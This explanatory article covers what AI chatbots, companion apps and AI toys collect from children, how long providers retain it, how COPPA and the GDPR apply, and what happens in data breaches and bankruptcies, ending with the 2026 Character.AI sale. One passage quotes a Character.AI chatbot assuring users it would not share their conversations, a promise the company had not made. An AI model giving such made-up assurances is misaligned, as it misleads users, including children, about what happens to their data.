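# Childhood data held by AI systems and its long-term consequences for adults

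## What AI systems collect from children, and the laws that apply

Childhood data held by AI systems is the information companies gather when people under 18 use chatbots, companion apps, voice assistants, AI toys and AI tools at school. Most chatbots now run on a large language model, a statistical system fitted to an enormous body of text. Companies store what children tell AI systems, draw conclusions from it, and in many cases use it to build later models. Some of this information can still exist when the children have grown up, and it may then affect them.

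How childhood data held by AI systems will affect people as adults is still mostly a matter of inference. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and children who were younger than about fourteen then are still under 18. Nobody can yet trace a person from a first chatbot conversation at six to a job application at thirty. There is much better evidence on what children do with these systems today and what companies collect.

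### How many children use AI, and for what

The fullest US figures come from *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a March 2026 survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families. It found that 67 percent had used a chatbot, including 58 percent of those aged 9 to 12 and 77 percent of those aged 16 and 17. Among children who used AI of any kind, 89 percent used it for fun and 85 percent for schoolwork. The more personal uses matter most for a record that may last. Of the AI users, 57 percent had asked about their health or body, 49 percent had sought advice about their future, and 37 percent had discussed feelings or personal problems, including 29 percent of AI users aged 9 to 12.

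The 37 percent is a share of AI users, or roughly 32 percent of all the children surveyed. That is still far above the figure for US teenagers. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 percent had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot. The Pew Research Center survey covered 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, of whom 64 percent used chatbots and 54 percent had used them for schoolwork. Growth in use over the six months between the surveys may explain a little of the gap. The wording probably explains more, because a fourteen-year-old who asks how to answer a cruel text from a friend has discussed a personal problem but may not think of it as emotional support. Since the company receives the same words whatever the child would call them, the broader question is the better guide to what gets stored.

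British figures are somewhat lower. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, reported in *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) that 56 percent of children aged 8 to 17 used AI and 11 percent had used it as someone to talk to or "as a friend".

Younger children are more likely to use voice assistants than chatbots. Pew Research Center's *11% of parents say their child uses a smartwatch* reports that in a May 2025 survey, 37 percent of US parents with a child aged 12 or under said the child used a voice assistant, and 8 percent said the child used a chatbot. The chatbot figure is now old and may have been low even then, because parents tend to underestimate their children's use. McClain and colleagues found that only about half of parents thought their teenager used chatbots.

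*Most Kids Use AI Chatbots, Some Seeking Advice on Sensitive Topics* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports that many young people turn to chatbots for guidance after confusing or harmful experiences online, including sexual ones.

### What the systems collect

The children in Common Sense Media's survey named ChatGPT most often as the AI they used. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company collects users' prompts and uploaded files, images, audio and video. It also collects the date of birth on the account, IP address, device identifiers, times of use and approximate location, plus precise location if the user chooses to share it.

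ChatGPT also produces notes about its users, which OpenAI calls memories. At first it saved them mainly when given a strong cue, such as a request to remember a coming trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added a process that compiles memories in the background from past chats, so ChatGPT can keep notes about a child who never asked it to. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not delete the memories made from it, which the user must delete separately, and the company may use memories to improve its models unless the user switches this off. A parent whose account is linked to a teenager's can manage some of the teenager's memory settings.

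Companion apps offer a continuing relationship with an invented character and invite longer and more intimate talk. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, the August 2025 policy of one such service, Character.AI, covered chats, voice recordings, demographic details and location, and allowed the company to infer users' preferences, target advertising and train models. *Beyond algorithms* (Vosloo and Aptel, 2025), an essay from UNICEF's research office, describes a loop in which a chatbot tailored to a child's interests, moods and fears leads the child to reveal more of them. The loop is plausible, but the persuasion experiment the essay relies on did not involve children.

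Voice assistants and toys also record children's voices. Software turns the speech into text, so one question can leave both an audio file and a transcript. The audio can also yield a voiceprint, a numerical description that identifies the speaker. Researchers for Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) tested three talking toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, and read the privacy policies. They say that AI toys as a category collect recordings, transcripts, patterns of use, estimates of emotional tone, and "insights" into a child's development and interests. The researchers thought these insights had little value. A child who keeps asking about dinosaurs, for example, may only have learned that the toy responds well to that topic. Some toys listen all the time and also pick up what the rest of the family says.

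In January 2026, two security researchers used an ordinary Gmail account to open a web portal belonging to the maker of Bondu, a toy marketed for ages three to nine. According to a letter that US senator Margaret Hassan (2026) sent the company, the portal exposed more than 50,000 conversation transcripts, along with children's names, birthdates, likes and dislikes, and the names of their relatives. The company fixed the fault quickly. Hassan asked, among other things, whether adults who had used the toy as children could ask for their data to be deleted.

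School tools collect much the same typed material as other chatbots, often under an account the school set up in the pupil's real name. In the 2026 survey, Common Sense Media found that 44 percent of children who used AI did so on a school computer or tablet. Keeping chatbots off the family's own devices would block only part of these children's access.

### The record, the profile and the model

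Nora, a hypothetical nine-year-old, types to a homework chatbot, "I didn't finish my fractions because my mum is back in hospital for her chemo." When she is an adult, that sentence can still be stored as a record, contribute to a profile of her, and influence a trained model.

The childhood record is the stored data: the sentence Nora typed, the account it came from, the time, and any recording or transcript. A note such as "Nora's mother is having chemotherapy" is also part of the record, since it only restates what she typed. An employee can search for the record and read it, a thief can copy it, and the company can find it by account number and delete it. It also contains medical information about Nora's mother, who may never have used the chatbot.

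A profile consists of conclusions, scores or labels that someone infers from the record. From Nora's sentence a company might infer "stress at home", "falling behind in mathematics" or "family with high medical costs". She typed none of these, and all of them may be wrong by the spring. A company that stores a label separately can delete the sentence and keep the label, and then nobody can check the label against what she wrote. OpenAI's policy rules out processing sensitive data to infer characteristics about users, although the company does estimate their ages. The toy makers' "insights" for parents are closer to a full profile.

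The model takes more explaining. A language model is a very large formula containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the process of adjusting them to fit a body of data. Software cuts the text into short pieces called tokens. The model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose that after "my mum is back in" it gives "hospital" a probability of 0.02. The software scores the error as the negative logarithm of that probability, here −ln(0.02), or about 3.91. It then works out, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a very small step in the direction that reduces the error:

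new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error)

After the step, the model might give "hospital" a probability of 0.021, for an error of 3.86. The developer repeats this over trillions of tokens. Each step averages the corrections from many passages, so Nora's sentence and thousands written by other people all nudge the weights at once.

Each of the model's weights reflects a vast number of passages, and each passage has slightly changed a vast number of weights. The model therefore has no row of Nora's words, as a database might have under her user number, that an engineer could remove without affecting the others. A model can still sometimes reproduce a passage from its training data, which researchers call memorisation. This is more likely to happen with text that recurs many times than with a sentence typed once.

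Deleting Nora's chat after a model has trained on it does not change the model's weights. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* that a developer may therefore keep using data it no longer stores. They compared the privacy policies of six large US chatbot developers and concluded that all six trained on users' chats by default, and that four appeared to include chats from minors. For three of those four, they inferred this because the companies accepted users from the age of 13 and did not mention treating minors' data differently.

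### COPPA and the GDPR

The main US law is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), passed in 1998. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, writes the detailed rule under the act and enforces it. The current version, *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), covers online services directed to children under 13, and other services that have actual knowledge that they are collecting personal information from a child under 13. Before collecting this information, the operator must notify a parent and obtain verifiable parental consent, which means confirming by a reliable method that a parent has agreed. Parents can review what the operator has collected, have it deleted and stop further collection. The operator must also keep the data secure, limit how long it is stored, and require no more than an activity reasonably needs.

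Whether COPPA applies often depends on whether a company has "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13. If Nora's chatbot is a product for primary schools, COPPA applies from her first message. If she uses a general-purpose chatbot and enters a false year of birth, the company may have no duty to ask her parents before keeping what she writes. OpenAI's policy excludes children under 13, and the company says it will investigate reports of such users and delete their data where appropriate. Yet more than half of US children aged 9 to 12 have used a chatbot of some kind. Services that attract children without mainly targeting them may ask visitors their age and apply COPPA only to those who give an age under 13. During the latest revision, some commenters wanted a stronger check than the child's own word, but the Federal Trade Commission declined to require one, citing a lack of evidence on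 costs and benefits.

That revision took effect on June 23, 2025, and companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of it. It added biometric identifiers, such as voiceprints, to the definition of personal information and changed the rules on data security, retention and deletion. The FTC had also proposed provisions for educational technology, including one that would have let schools authorise collection in place of parents. The agency dropped these provisions because the Department of Education was planning changes to its own rules on student records, so AI tools in classrooms remain under the FTC's older guidance.

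The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, has applied since May 2018. It protects people of every age and covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. An organisation needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. King and colleagues note that AI developers typically rely on a contract, consent or "legitimate interest". Legitimate interest allows a company to use data for its own purposes unless the person's interests outweigh them, and the regulation calls for particular care when that person is a child. Where an online service relies on a child's consent, a parent must give or authorise it if the child is under 16, though member states can lower that age to as young as 13. Health data, which would include the illness in Nora's sentence, needs a further, narrower justification. National data protection authorities enforce the regulation, and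 the UK has kept its own version since leaving the EU.

The GDPR gives people rights over data about them, which they still have as adults, whereas the COPPA rule lets parents review and delete their child's data.

COPPA does not cover data that companies collect from US teenagers aged 13 to 17, and the country has no general federal privacy law, although the FTC can still pursue companies for unfair or deceptive conduct. Some states add protections. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents find out what a company holds about them, correct it, delete it and opt out of its sale, and it requires companies to get permission before selling the data of anyone under 16. New York's Child Data Protection Act, in effect since June 2025, goes further for minors. A company it covers may process the data of a user under 18 only where this is strictly necessary for certain purposes or where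 the company has informed consent.

King and colleagues counted nineteen other states that had passed consumer privacy laws since California's took effect in 2020. They add that none of these laws explicitly regulates AI, so it can be unclear what protection a chat has when a developer wants to use it for training. In a state without such a law, a fourteen-year-old's conversations have little more protection than an adult's, and much depends on what the company has promised in its privacy policy.

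## How long childhood conversations are kept

A childhood chat can directly affect an adult only if someone still has a copy. Retention means keeping data after it has been used, so anything a company still stores after its chatbot has answered a child's question is retained. A retention limit sets the date by which the company must delete that data.

A chatbot's memory feature controls what it draws on in later answers, which is separate from how long conversations are kept. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, turning memory off does not delete past chats, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns the feature back on. An option labelled "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to raise a subject but leaves the original conversation in storage. A teenager could easily assume that a conversation no longer exists because the chatbot has stopped mentioning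 it.

Companies also make backups, spare copies that let engineers restore a system after a failure. A backup can hold a chat for months after the company has removed it from its main systems.

### The copies of one conversation

Suppose Nora, now fourteen, tells a chatbot that she has been skipping lunch because of what other girls say about her body. The next day she regrets it and deletes the conversation. It disappears from her account at once, and the company normally removes it from its main systems within weeks and from its backups within months. Other copies may remain, and more than one company may have made them.

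The live log is the conversation Nora can see and reopen. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, archiving a chat only hides it, while deleting it schedules it for permanent removal in 30 days. If Nora uploaded a photograph and ChatGPT saved it to her file library, she has to delete it separately.

ChatGPT may save a memory from a chat, such as "has been skipping lunch", which can remain after the chat is deleted. If the user deletes the memory too, OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days. Deleting a chat in Gemini, Google's chatbot, by contrast, stops Gemini from using it to personalise later answers.

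Under Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may keep a chat for up to two years if an automated system flags it as breaking the usage policy. It may keep the chat's safety scores for up to seven years. The company could therefore hold a score for five years after deleting the chat that produced it, and nobody could then check whether the system had mistaken a worried girl's message for a request for dieting tips.

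Human reviewers may have a copy as well. Google sends a sample of Gemini chats to reviewers, who rate the answers and suggest better ones. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* states that it keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, along with related data such as language, device type and location, even if the user deletes the original. Google disconnects each chat from the user's account before a service provider's reviewers see it. This protects Nora from a curious reviewer, but it also means she can't delete the copy.

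Backups of deleted data usually expire without any further action. Google generally takes about two months to delete data from its main systems, including up to a month in which it can recover anything deleted by mistake. Its encrypted backups can hold the data for up to six months.

The last copy may be in a de-identified dataset, from which the company has removed names and account details so that it can use the conversations for research or training. If OpenAI has already de-identified Nora's chat, deleting the original does not delete this copy, and the company gives no date by which it will delete it. OpenAI promises not to try to re-identify such data unless the law requires it. But the copy may still contain what she typed, and a message that mentions her school, her swimming club and her best friend could identify her.

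### What the providers promise

The stated periods differ most for chats that nobody deletes.

| Service | If nobody deletes the chat | After the user deletes it | What may last longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | No time limit | Up to 30 days | De-identified chats, and chats needed for security or legal reasons; no fixed period |
| Gemini, usual settings (Google) | 18 months; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | About 2 months; backups up to 6 months | Human-reviewed chats, up to 3 years |
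| Gemini, activity saving off (Google) | 72 hours | Not applicable | Chats sent with feedback, up to 3 years |
| Claude (Anthropic) | "As long as reasonably necessary" | Up to 30 days | Training copies, 5 years if the user allows training; flagged chats, 2 years; safety scores, 7 years |
| Bondu toy (Bondu) | No period on its privacy page | Parents can request deletion; no period given | No period given |

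Few fourteen-year-olds will clear out their old chats, so the default retention period matters more than the option to delete. Gemini's default settings would delete Nora's conversation from her account before she turned sixteen. In ChatGPT, it could still be there when she is thirty if she keeps the account and OpenAI still runs the service. King and colleagues also found that some developers kept chats indefinitely.

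OpenAI's published retention periods are the same for teenagers as for adults. Anthropic restricts Claude to adults, so it has no shorter retention period for children, and the adult period applies to a child who gives a false age to use Claude.

In some countries, though not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, parents can give a child under 13 access to Google's Gemini. Google says in its guidance for parents that the Keep Activity setting, which saves chats to an account, is unavailable to these children. When the setting is off, Google normally keeps chats for 72 hours, so it probably keeps these children's chats for the same period, although it does not say so explicitly.

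Sending feedback may cause a child's chats to be kept longer. The same guidance suggests that children can mark inappropriate answers as bad responses. For users in general, sending feedback with activity saving off also sends Google up to 24 hours of recent chats, which it may keep for up to three years once reviewers have seen them. If that rule also covers supervised children, a child who follows Google's suggestion could cause chats that would otherwise be kept for three days to be kept for up to three years.

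Bondu's promises are harder to assess. The company stated on a privacy page last updated in March 2026 that it did not retain voice recordings and that it anonymised conversation data. Yet the portal two researchers opened that January showed transcripts beside children's names and birthdates. *Hacking An AI Children's Toy* (Thacker, 2026) also described audio recordings that Bondu stored and automatically deleted after a set period. A parent cannot tell from the privacy page whether Bondu had changed its practice by March or does not count brief storage as retention.

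### Why companies keep conversations

The most obvious sensible reason for companies to keep some of this material is continuity. A pupil working on a history project may want to find last week's notes, and a chatbot can't interpret "try the second one again" without the earlier part of the conversation. Bondu tells parents that it stores data so its toy can "learn and grow" with the child.

Safety is a stronger reason to keep particular conversations after a user deletes them. Otherwise, someone who used a chatbot to plan the abuse of a child could destroy the evidence by deleting the conversation. OpenAI reserves the right to keep content and accounts that it has banned, and Google uses even the copies it keeps for only 72 hours to protect users and the public. Companies must also answer subpoenas and keep payment records. OpenAI keeps a record of each deletion request to show later that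 it complied.

These reasons justify keeping some conversations, but not keeping all of them for decades. A safety team needs the chats its systems flag and a short window in which to find others, but a schoolgirl's questions about fractions have little value to an investigator ten years later. Some products store much less. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* reports that Meta has begun to offer an "Incognito Chat" in which its servers process a question without storing it, and that Apple handles many requests on the user's device. With less storage, the chatbot has less history to draw on. Some children and parents would accept that, and continuity is a good reason to offer them the choice.

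### The legal limits

The revised COPPA rule sets the most specific US limit. According to Data Protection Report, a law-firm blog, a company may keep personal information collected online from a child under 13 only as long as reasonably necessary for the specific purpose for which it was collected. The company must then delete the information securely and may never keep it indefinitely. It must also publish a written retention policy that states why it collects the data, its business need for keeping the data, and a timeframe for deletion.

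Breaking the rule could cost a company $53,088 per violation in 2025. Data Protection Report doubted that regulators would routinely check whether companies delete data, but noted that after security incidents they had begun to fine companies for keeping too much. Someone else may already have the data by the time such a fine is issued.

The COPPA rule does not protect Nora at fourteen, but if she lives in the European Union, the GDPR limits how long a company may keep her data. Under the storage limitation principle in Article 5(1)(e), an organisation may keep data in a form that identifies a person only as long as its purposes require, with exceptions for archives in the public interest, research and statistics. The regulation does not cover anonymous data, but it does cover data that someone could still link back to Nora, even if the company has replaced her name with a code.

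Neither law sets a maximum number of years. Kinzoo makes a messaging app for children. Its *Data Retention Policy* cites the European principle, rules out keeping children's data indefinitely and sets retention periods for different types of data. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* gives no fixed period for chats that haven't been deleted, and its retention terms match the American ones.

How long a company can keep data under a phrase such as "as long as reasonably necessary" depends on the purpose, which the company chooses. Answering a child's message takes a few seconds, but letting the child reopen the conversation or personalising later answers can justify keeping it for as long as the account exists. Google also lists developing new services among its uses of Gemini data, and that work has no natural end. A company can therefore describe many years of storage as necessary under the same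 policy.

The COPPA rule leaves less room for this because a company has to tie each purpose to a business need and commit to a timeframe that a regulator can check, though it could still choose a long one. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely. European regulators can also dispute a company's view of what is necessary, but the GDPR does not require the company to publish a deletion date in advance. A published date makes it much easier for a parent to work out whether a chat will be kept beyond childhood.

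### When records outlast the promise

A court order can prevent a company from deleting chats it would otherwise delete. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for using its articles without permission, and in May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve users' ChatGPT conversations as possible evidence, including those users had deleted. The order covered free accounts and most paid ones, but not ChatGPT Edu, the version sold to educational institutions. Whether it covered a student's conversations could therefore depend on whether the student used an institution's account or a personal one.

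OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) calls the demand an overreach that conflicts with the company's privacy commitments. OpenAI is a party to the case and has an interest in describing the order unfavourably. Courts routinely require parties to a lawsuit to preserve possible evidence so that they can't delete whatever might count against them, but the users had no part in this dispute. A fifteen-year-old who deleted a conversation in June 2025 had good reason to expect it to be gone by August.

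OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025. That October, OpenAI reported that it was still storing some user data from April to September 2025 because the newspaper continued to demand it. Only a small legal and security team could access this data, and OpenAI was no longer required to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It gave no date for deleting the rest. OpenAI's stated terms allow longer retention where the law requires it, so the company had not broken them. Any company's promise to delete chats within 30 days is subject to the same exception, and a child who deletes a chat has no way of knowing that a court has suspended that promise.

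Leaks do more lasting damage, because a company cannot delete copies that strangers have made. CloudPets were stuffed animals that let children and relatives exchange recorded messages through a phone app. In February 2017 the security researcher Troy Hunt reported that their maker had left a database online without a password. It held details of more than 800,000 accounts and the locations of about 2.2 million voice messages, which anyone with the right web address could play. Several people had found the database before Hunt wrote about it, and intruders had deleted its contents and demanded a ransom. A child whose messages were exposed at age ten is now about nineteen.

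The Bondu exposure in 2026 involved fewer records but much more detailed ones, because the toy holds conversations with children. OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026) reports 50,000 chat logs, which probably came from far fewer children, since one child can produce many. Thacker writes that the company took the portal offline ten minutes after his colleague emailed the full report to its chief executive, and that its lead engineer worked on repairs until six in the morning. The company also found other faults in the rules that decide which records each user may read.

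Bondu automatically deleted audio, which limited how many recordings could be exposed. But it kept the transcripts, and according to Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with children* (2026), the portal exposed every chat except those that someone had deleted by hand.

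## What happens to the records when the company fails or is sold

Childhood records can also reach strangers without a leak, because a company that fails or changes owners can sell them along with its other property. In the United States, the issue first arose with Toysmart, an online seller of educational toys in which Disney held a majority stake. Its privacy policy had promised never to share customers' information with a third party. Toysmart stopped trading in May 2000 and within weeks was offering its customer database for sale, including family profiles with children's names and birthdates.

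The Federal Trade Commission sued that July. It argued that a sale would make the original promise deceptive, and it added a claim that Toysmart had broken COPPA by collecting children's details without parental consent. Under a settlement reached soon after, Toysmart would delete the data it had collected in breach of COPPA. It could sell the rest only as part of the whole business, to a buyer in a related market that agreed to keep the old privacy policy. Orson Swindle, a commissioner who voted against the settlement, thought the agency should hold the company to its promise and allow no sale. Dozens of states also objected, and the judge declined to approve any terms before a buyer appeared. No buyer did, and in January 2001 a Disney subsidiary paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed.

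Toysmart's promise gave its customers so little protection because of how bankruptcy works. When a company files, everything it owns goes into an estate for the benefit of its creditors, and its managers must try to get a good price for it. Customer data is often one of the few things anyone wants to buy. If the company then breaks a promise to its customers, they usually get only a claim for money, which ranks alongside the claims of unpaid suppliers, who may receive a few cents on the dollar. It is also hard to put a dollar value on a child's birthdate. The buyer normally takes the property "free and clear", so old claims against the seller do not follow it.

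In 2005, Congress added a provision to the Bankruptcy Code that applies if, on the day a company files, its privacy policy prohibits it from passing personally identifiable information to outsiders. The company may then sell that information only if the sale is consistent with the policy, or if a judge approves the sale after the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman. To approve it, the judge must also find that nobody has shown that the sale would break other laws. The ombudsman is an independent expert who can advise the court on what customers stand to lose or gain and on less harmful alternatives, but cannot veto the sale.

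The outcome therefore depends largely on how the company worded its own policy. Policies now routinely allow data to be transferred in a merger or bankruptcy, so the company can argue that it never prohibited the sale and that the court doesn't need an ombudsman. The 2005 definition of personally identifiable information is also poorly suited to chatbots. It lists names, addresses, phone numbers, card numbers and other details that would let somebody contact or identify a person. A conversation about an eating disorder doesn't fit neatly into that list, though it may be the most sensitive record the company holds.

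The genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, and its customers came out of the process fairly well. The company held data on about 15 million people and had let parents send in their children's saliva. An ombudsman reported to the court, more than two dozen states sued to stop any sale without each customer's consent, and about 1.9 million customers asked the company to delete their data. In June the judge approved a $305 million sale to a nonprofit led by Anne Wojcicki, the company's co-founder. The nonprofit promised to follow the existing privacy policy and honour deletion requests. The sale did not require each customer's consent, so anyone who objected to the new owner had to delete their data.

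An ordinary takeover gets no such scrutiny. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, a Federal Trade Commission official wrote to both companies that WhatsApp's privacy promises still applied. Two years later WhatsApp changed its policy and began sharing some account data with Facebook. A healthy AI startup's records can pass to a buyer in the same way, and a child who uses its product may notice only an email about updated terms.

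### The Character.AI bankruptcy

The bankruptcy of Character.AI, a companion service, is now a much harder test of the 2005 provision. Lauren Giella recounts in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company had faced lawsuits over the deaths of teenage users and in 2025 stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. On October 12, 2026, it filed under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) set out a plan to sell or license substantially all its assets, free and clear of existing claims.

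The assets Character.AI put up for auction included the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts, about 2.1 million of them registered to minors. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the sale would also include IP addresses, location-related metadata, and internal risk scores that the company had assigned to users it flagged. The chats are direct records of childhood, and some of the children had talked to "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The risk scores are instead part of a profile of the user.

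The first dispute was over whether the court needed an ombudsman, which the US Trustee, the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog, requested on October 27. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community, the company replied that its privacy policy already permitted the transfer. The Trustee's office called the policy "ambiguous". Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the office also quoted what a Character.AI chatbot had told users who asked about privacy: "I won't share anything from our conversation unless you give the okay."

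A language model generated that sentence and no lawyer at the company approved it, but a fourteen-year-old is still far more likely to have read it than the privacy policy. The 2005 provision concerns policies that a company "discloses" to individuals, and Congress did not have in mind policies that a chatbot makes up. A judge might reasonably decide that the chatbot's assurance was not a policy. It could still matter under state laws against deceiving consumers, where courts usually consider what an ordinary user would have understood.

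At the end of October, Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. The Trustee appointed Lucy L. Thomson as ombudsman in a notice of November 18, which is listed in Jones's *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (2026). North Carolina's attorney general said that the ombudsman must report to the court before any sale goes through, according to a press release relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

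On November 14, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed in Delaware the day before, as its opening bidder. The LLC offered $10 million in cash, and would also take on some of the company's liabilities, for everything not covered by a separate deal with Disney. Such a bidder, known as a stalking horse, sets the minimum price at auction and usually receives a fee if it loses, here $350,000. Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge would approve the bidder only if the company named the backer, which turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

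The signed contract of November 16 put almost all the risk on the users. Rijo (2026) describes its terms in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. The contract required a court order that let the chats and account data move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties", protected the buyer from liability for users' interactions with the chatbots before the sale, and imposed no obligation on the buyer that the buyer had not accepted. Character.AI gave assurances about users' consent, age checks and its treatment of minors, but they would expire when the sale closed. Sellers' assurances often expire in bankruptcy sales, because the seller will soon have no money to pay for a broken one, but here the buyer made no matching promises about privacy or safety after that date.

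In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court what protections any sale of Character.AI should include. They worried that a new owner could reverse the limits on minors' use, which the company had adopted voluntarily (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The company's draft contract of early November met none of the states' nine conditions, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026).

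On November 20 a larger group of 42 attorneys general filed an objection. They quoted the privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", and argued that state law barred the sale of users' personal information, particularly chats from childhood and chats containing sensitive data. The argument matters because, under the 2005 provision, a judge cannot approve a sale that departs from a privacy policy if someone shows that it would violate other law. *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the states also complained that the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data. At a minimum, they wanted children's conversations and other sensitive information left out of the sale.

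The auction raised the price a good deal, and on December 2 Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid of over $32 million. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The full bid comes to only about $1.50 for each US account, and it also covers the brand, the apps and the AI models. Twenty-five years after Toysmart, Disney will pay $20 million for certain legal claims and a perpetual licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property.

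The company made one large concession in that announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026): "No accounts of under-18 users, or their associated data", would go to the buyer. Bradbury (2026) notes in *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale* that the 42 attorneys general had objected to an earlier version of the deal that lacked this exclusion. As of December 5, 2026, the court had not ruled. Judge Shannon is due to hear the matter on December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete the sale around December 31.

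### Fifteen when chatting, eighteen at the sale

Theo, a hypothetical user, was born on November 20, 2008. In the spring of 2024, when he was fifteen, he spent several weeks telling a "therapist" character that he was making himself sick after meals. He gave his real birthdate when he signed up. He turned eighteen last month.

On the most natural reading of the company's wording, the buyer gets Theo's chats. The company excluded accounts "of under-18 users", and he will be at least 18 on December 31. The states' objection would protect him because it covers users' chats that "were created when they were minors". The two tests produce different results for several kinds of user.

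| User | Company's exclusion, if it goes by age at the sale | States' test, by age when chatting |
|---|---|---|
| 15 when chatting, 16 at the sale | Does not transfer | Does not transfer |
| 15 when chatting, 18 at the sale | Transfers | Does not transfer |
| 15 when chatting, 16 at the sale, registered as an adult | Transfers, unless an age check has corrected the account | Does not transfer, if anyone can establish the true age |
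| 19 when chatting, 21 at the sale | Transfers | Transfers, unless the chat contains sensitive data |

There are probably a great many people like Theo. If the 2.1 million minors' accounts were spread evenly over the ages 13 to 17, about 420,000 of their owners would turn eighteen every year, and users have been reaching that age since 2022. This is only a guess at the scale, since some accounts are duplicates and some birthdates are false. But the people who have aged out could easily be a large fraction of the number the company has agreed to protect.

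A cut-off based on age at the time of sale also produces odd results for people close to eighteen. If a girl turns eighteen on January 5 and the deal closes on December 31 as planned, the buyer doesn't get the chats she had at fifteen. If the deal closes a week late, the buyer gets them, even though the chats are the same.

The company has a fair argument for going by current age. Theo is an adult, and he may want his account. Some people wrote stories with these characters for years and would be upset if a court removed everything from before their eighteenth birthday to protect them. An adult can also delete his own chats, which a child can't be relied on to do.

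That argument supports giving Theo the choice, but not making the transfer the default, because many people in his position will have forgotten the account or will never hear about the bankruptcy. Separating the old chats should not be difficult. A chat service normally stores the time of each message, and the account has a birthdate, so software can work out the user's stated age when he sent it. The company could hold back everything from before the user turned eighteen and release it to the buyer only if he logs in and asks for that. This would miss users who gave false birthdates, as would the company's own rule.

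Character.AI did not say in its announcement what would happen to the under-18 accounts it is excluding. Data that does not go to the buyer stays with the bankrupt company, which will have little money left to protect it and little reason to exist. Toysmart's list was destroyed because somebody paid for that. An order excluding the children's accounts would be much stronger if it also set a deletion date and required someone to certify the deletion, with an exception for evidence in the lawsuits.

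### The models in the sale

Smirks and Pangs is also buying the AI models, and the company's exclusion covers only accounts and their data. Jones notes that Character.AI, according to its own documentation, trains its models on users' interactions, which may contain personal information. Kentucky's attorney general has alleged that the training data included minors' emotional disclosures. If so, the buyer would get whatever the models had learned from those children, even without the 2.1 million accounts.

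The chats are a greater danger to Theo than the models, since a model is unlikely to reproduce one boy's messages. But the models are a large part of the platform's value to a buyer. If the company had no right to train on children's conversations, its creditors still receive money from that training when the platform is sold, even if the sale includes none of the childhood chats.

The attorneys general therefore asked the judge to exclude both the sensitive data and any models trained on it. They cited Federal Trade Commission orders requiring companies to destroy such models, including orders against WW International, over its Kurbo app, and the photo service Everalbum. Such orders usually punish the company that broke the law, but here much of the loss would fall on creditors, who may have done nothing wrong.

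How much they would lose depends on how the company built its models. According to the states' filings, as Jones describes them, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it kept records of where each model's training data came from, and of the consents and policies that applied. If the records are good, the ombudsman could find out which models used minors' chats, and the judge could allow the sale of those that did not. If every model used them, the buyer would have an app with no model behind it. It could connect the characters to another developer's model, but they would probably lose some of the personality that users had grown attached to. Jones wants the court to pause the sale of both data and models until it knows how the company built the models. That seems right for the models at least, since nobody can sensibly decide whether to exclude a model without knowing what went into it.

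### A platform sale or a data sale

Character.AI disputes how most of the press has described the deal, saying it "is not a sale of user data to a data buyer" because Smirks and Pangs will keep running the service and the information moves so that people can go on using their accounts, characters and chat histories. The attorneys general see the deal as a sale of intimate conversations that the company had promised not to sell.

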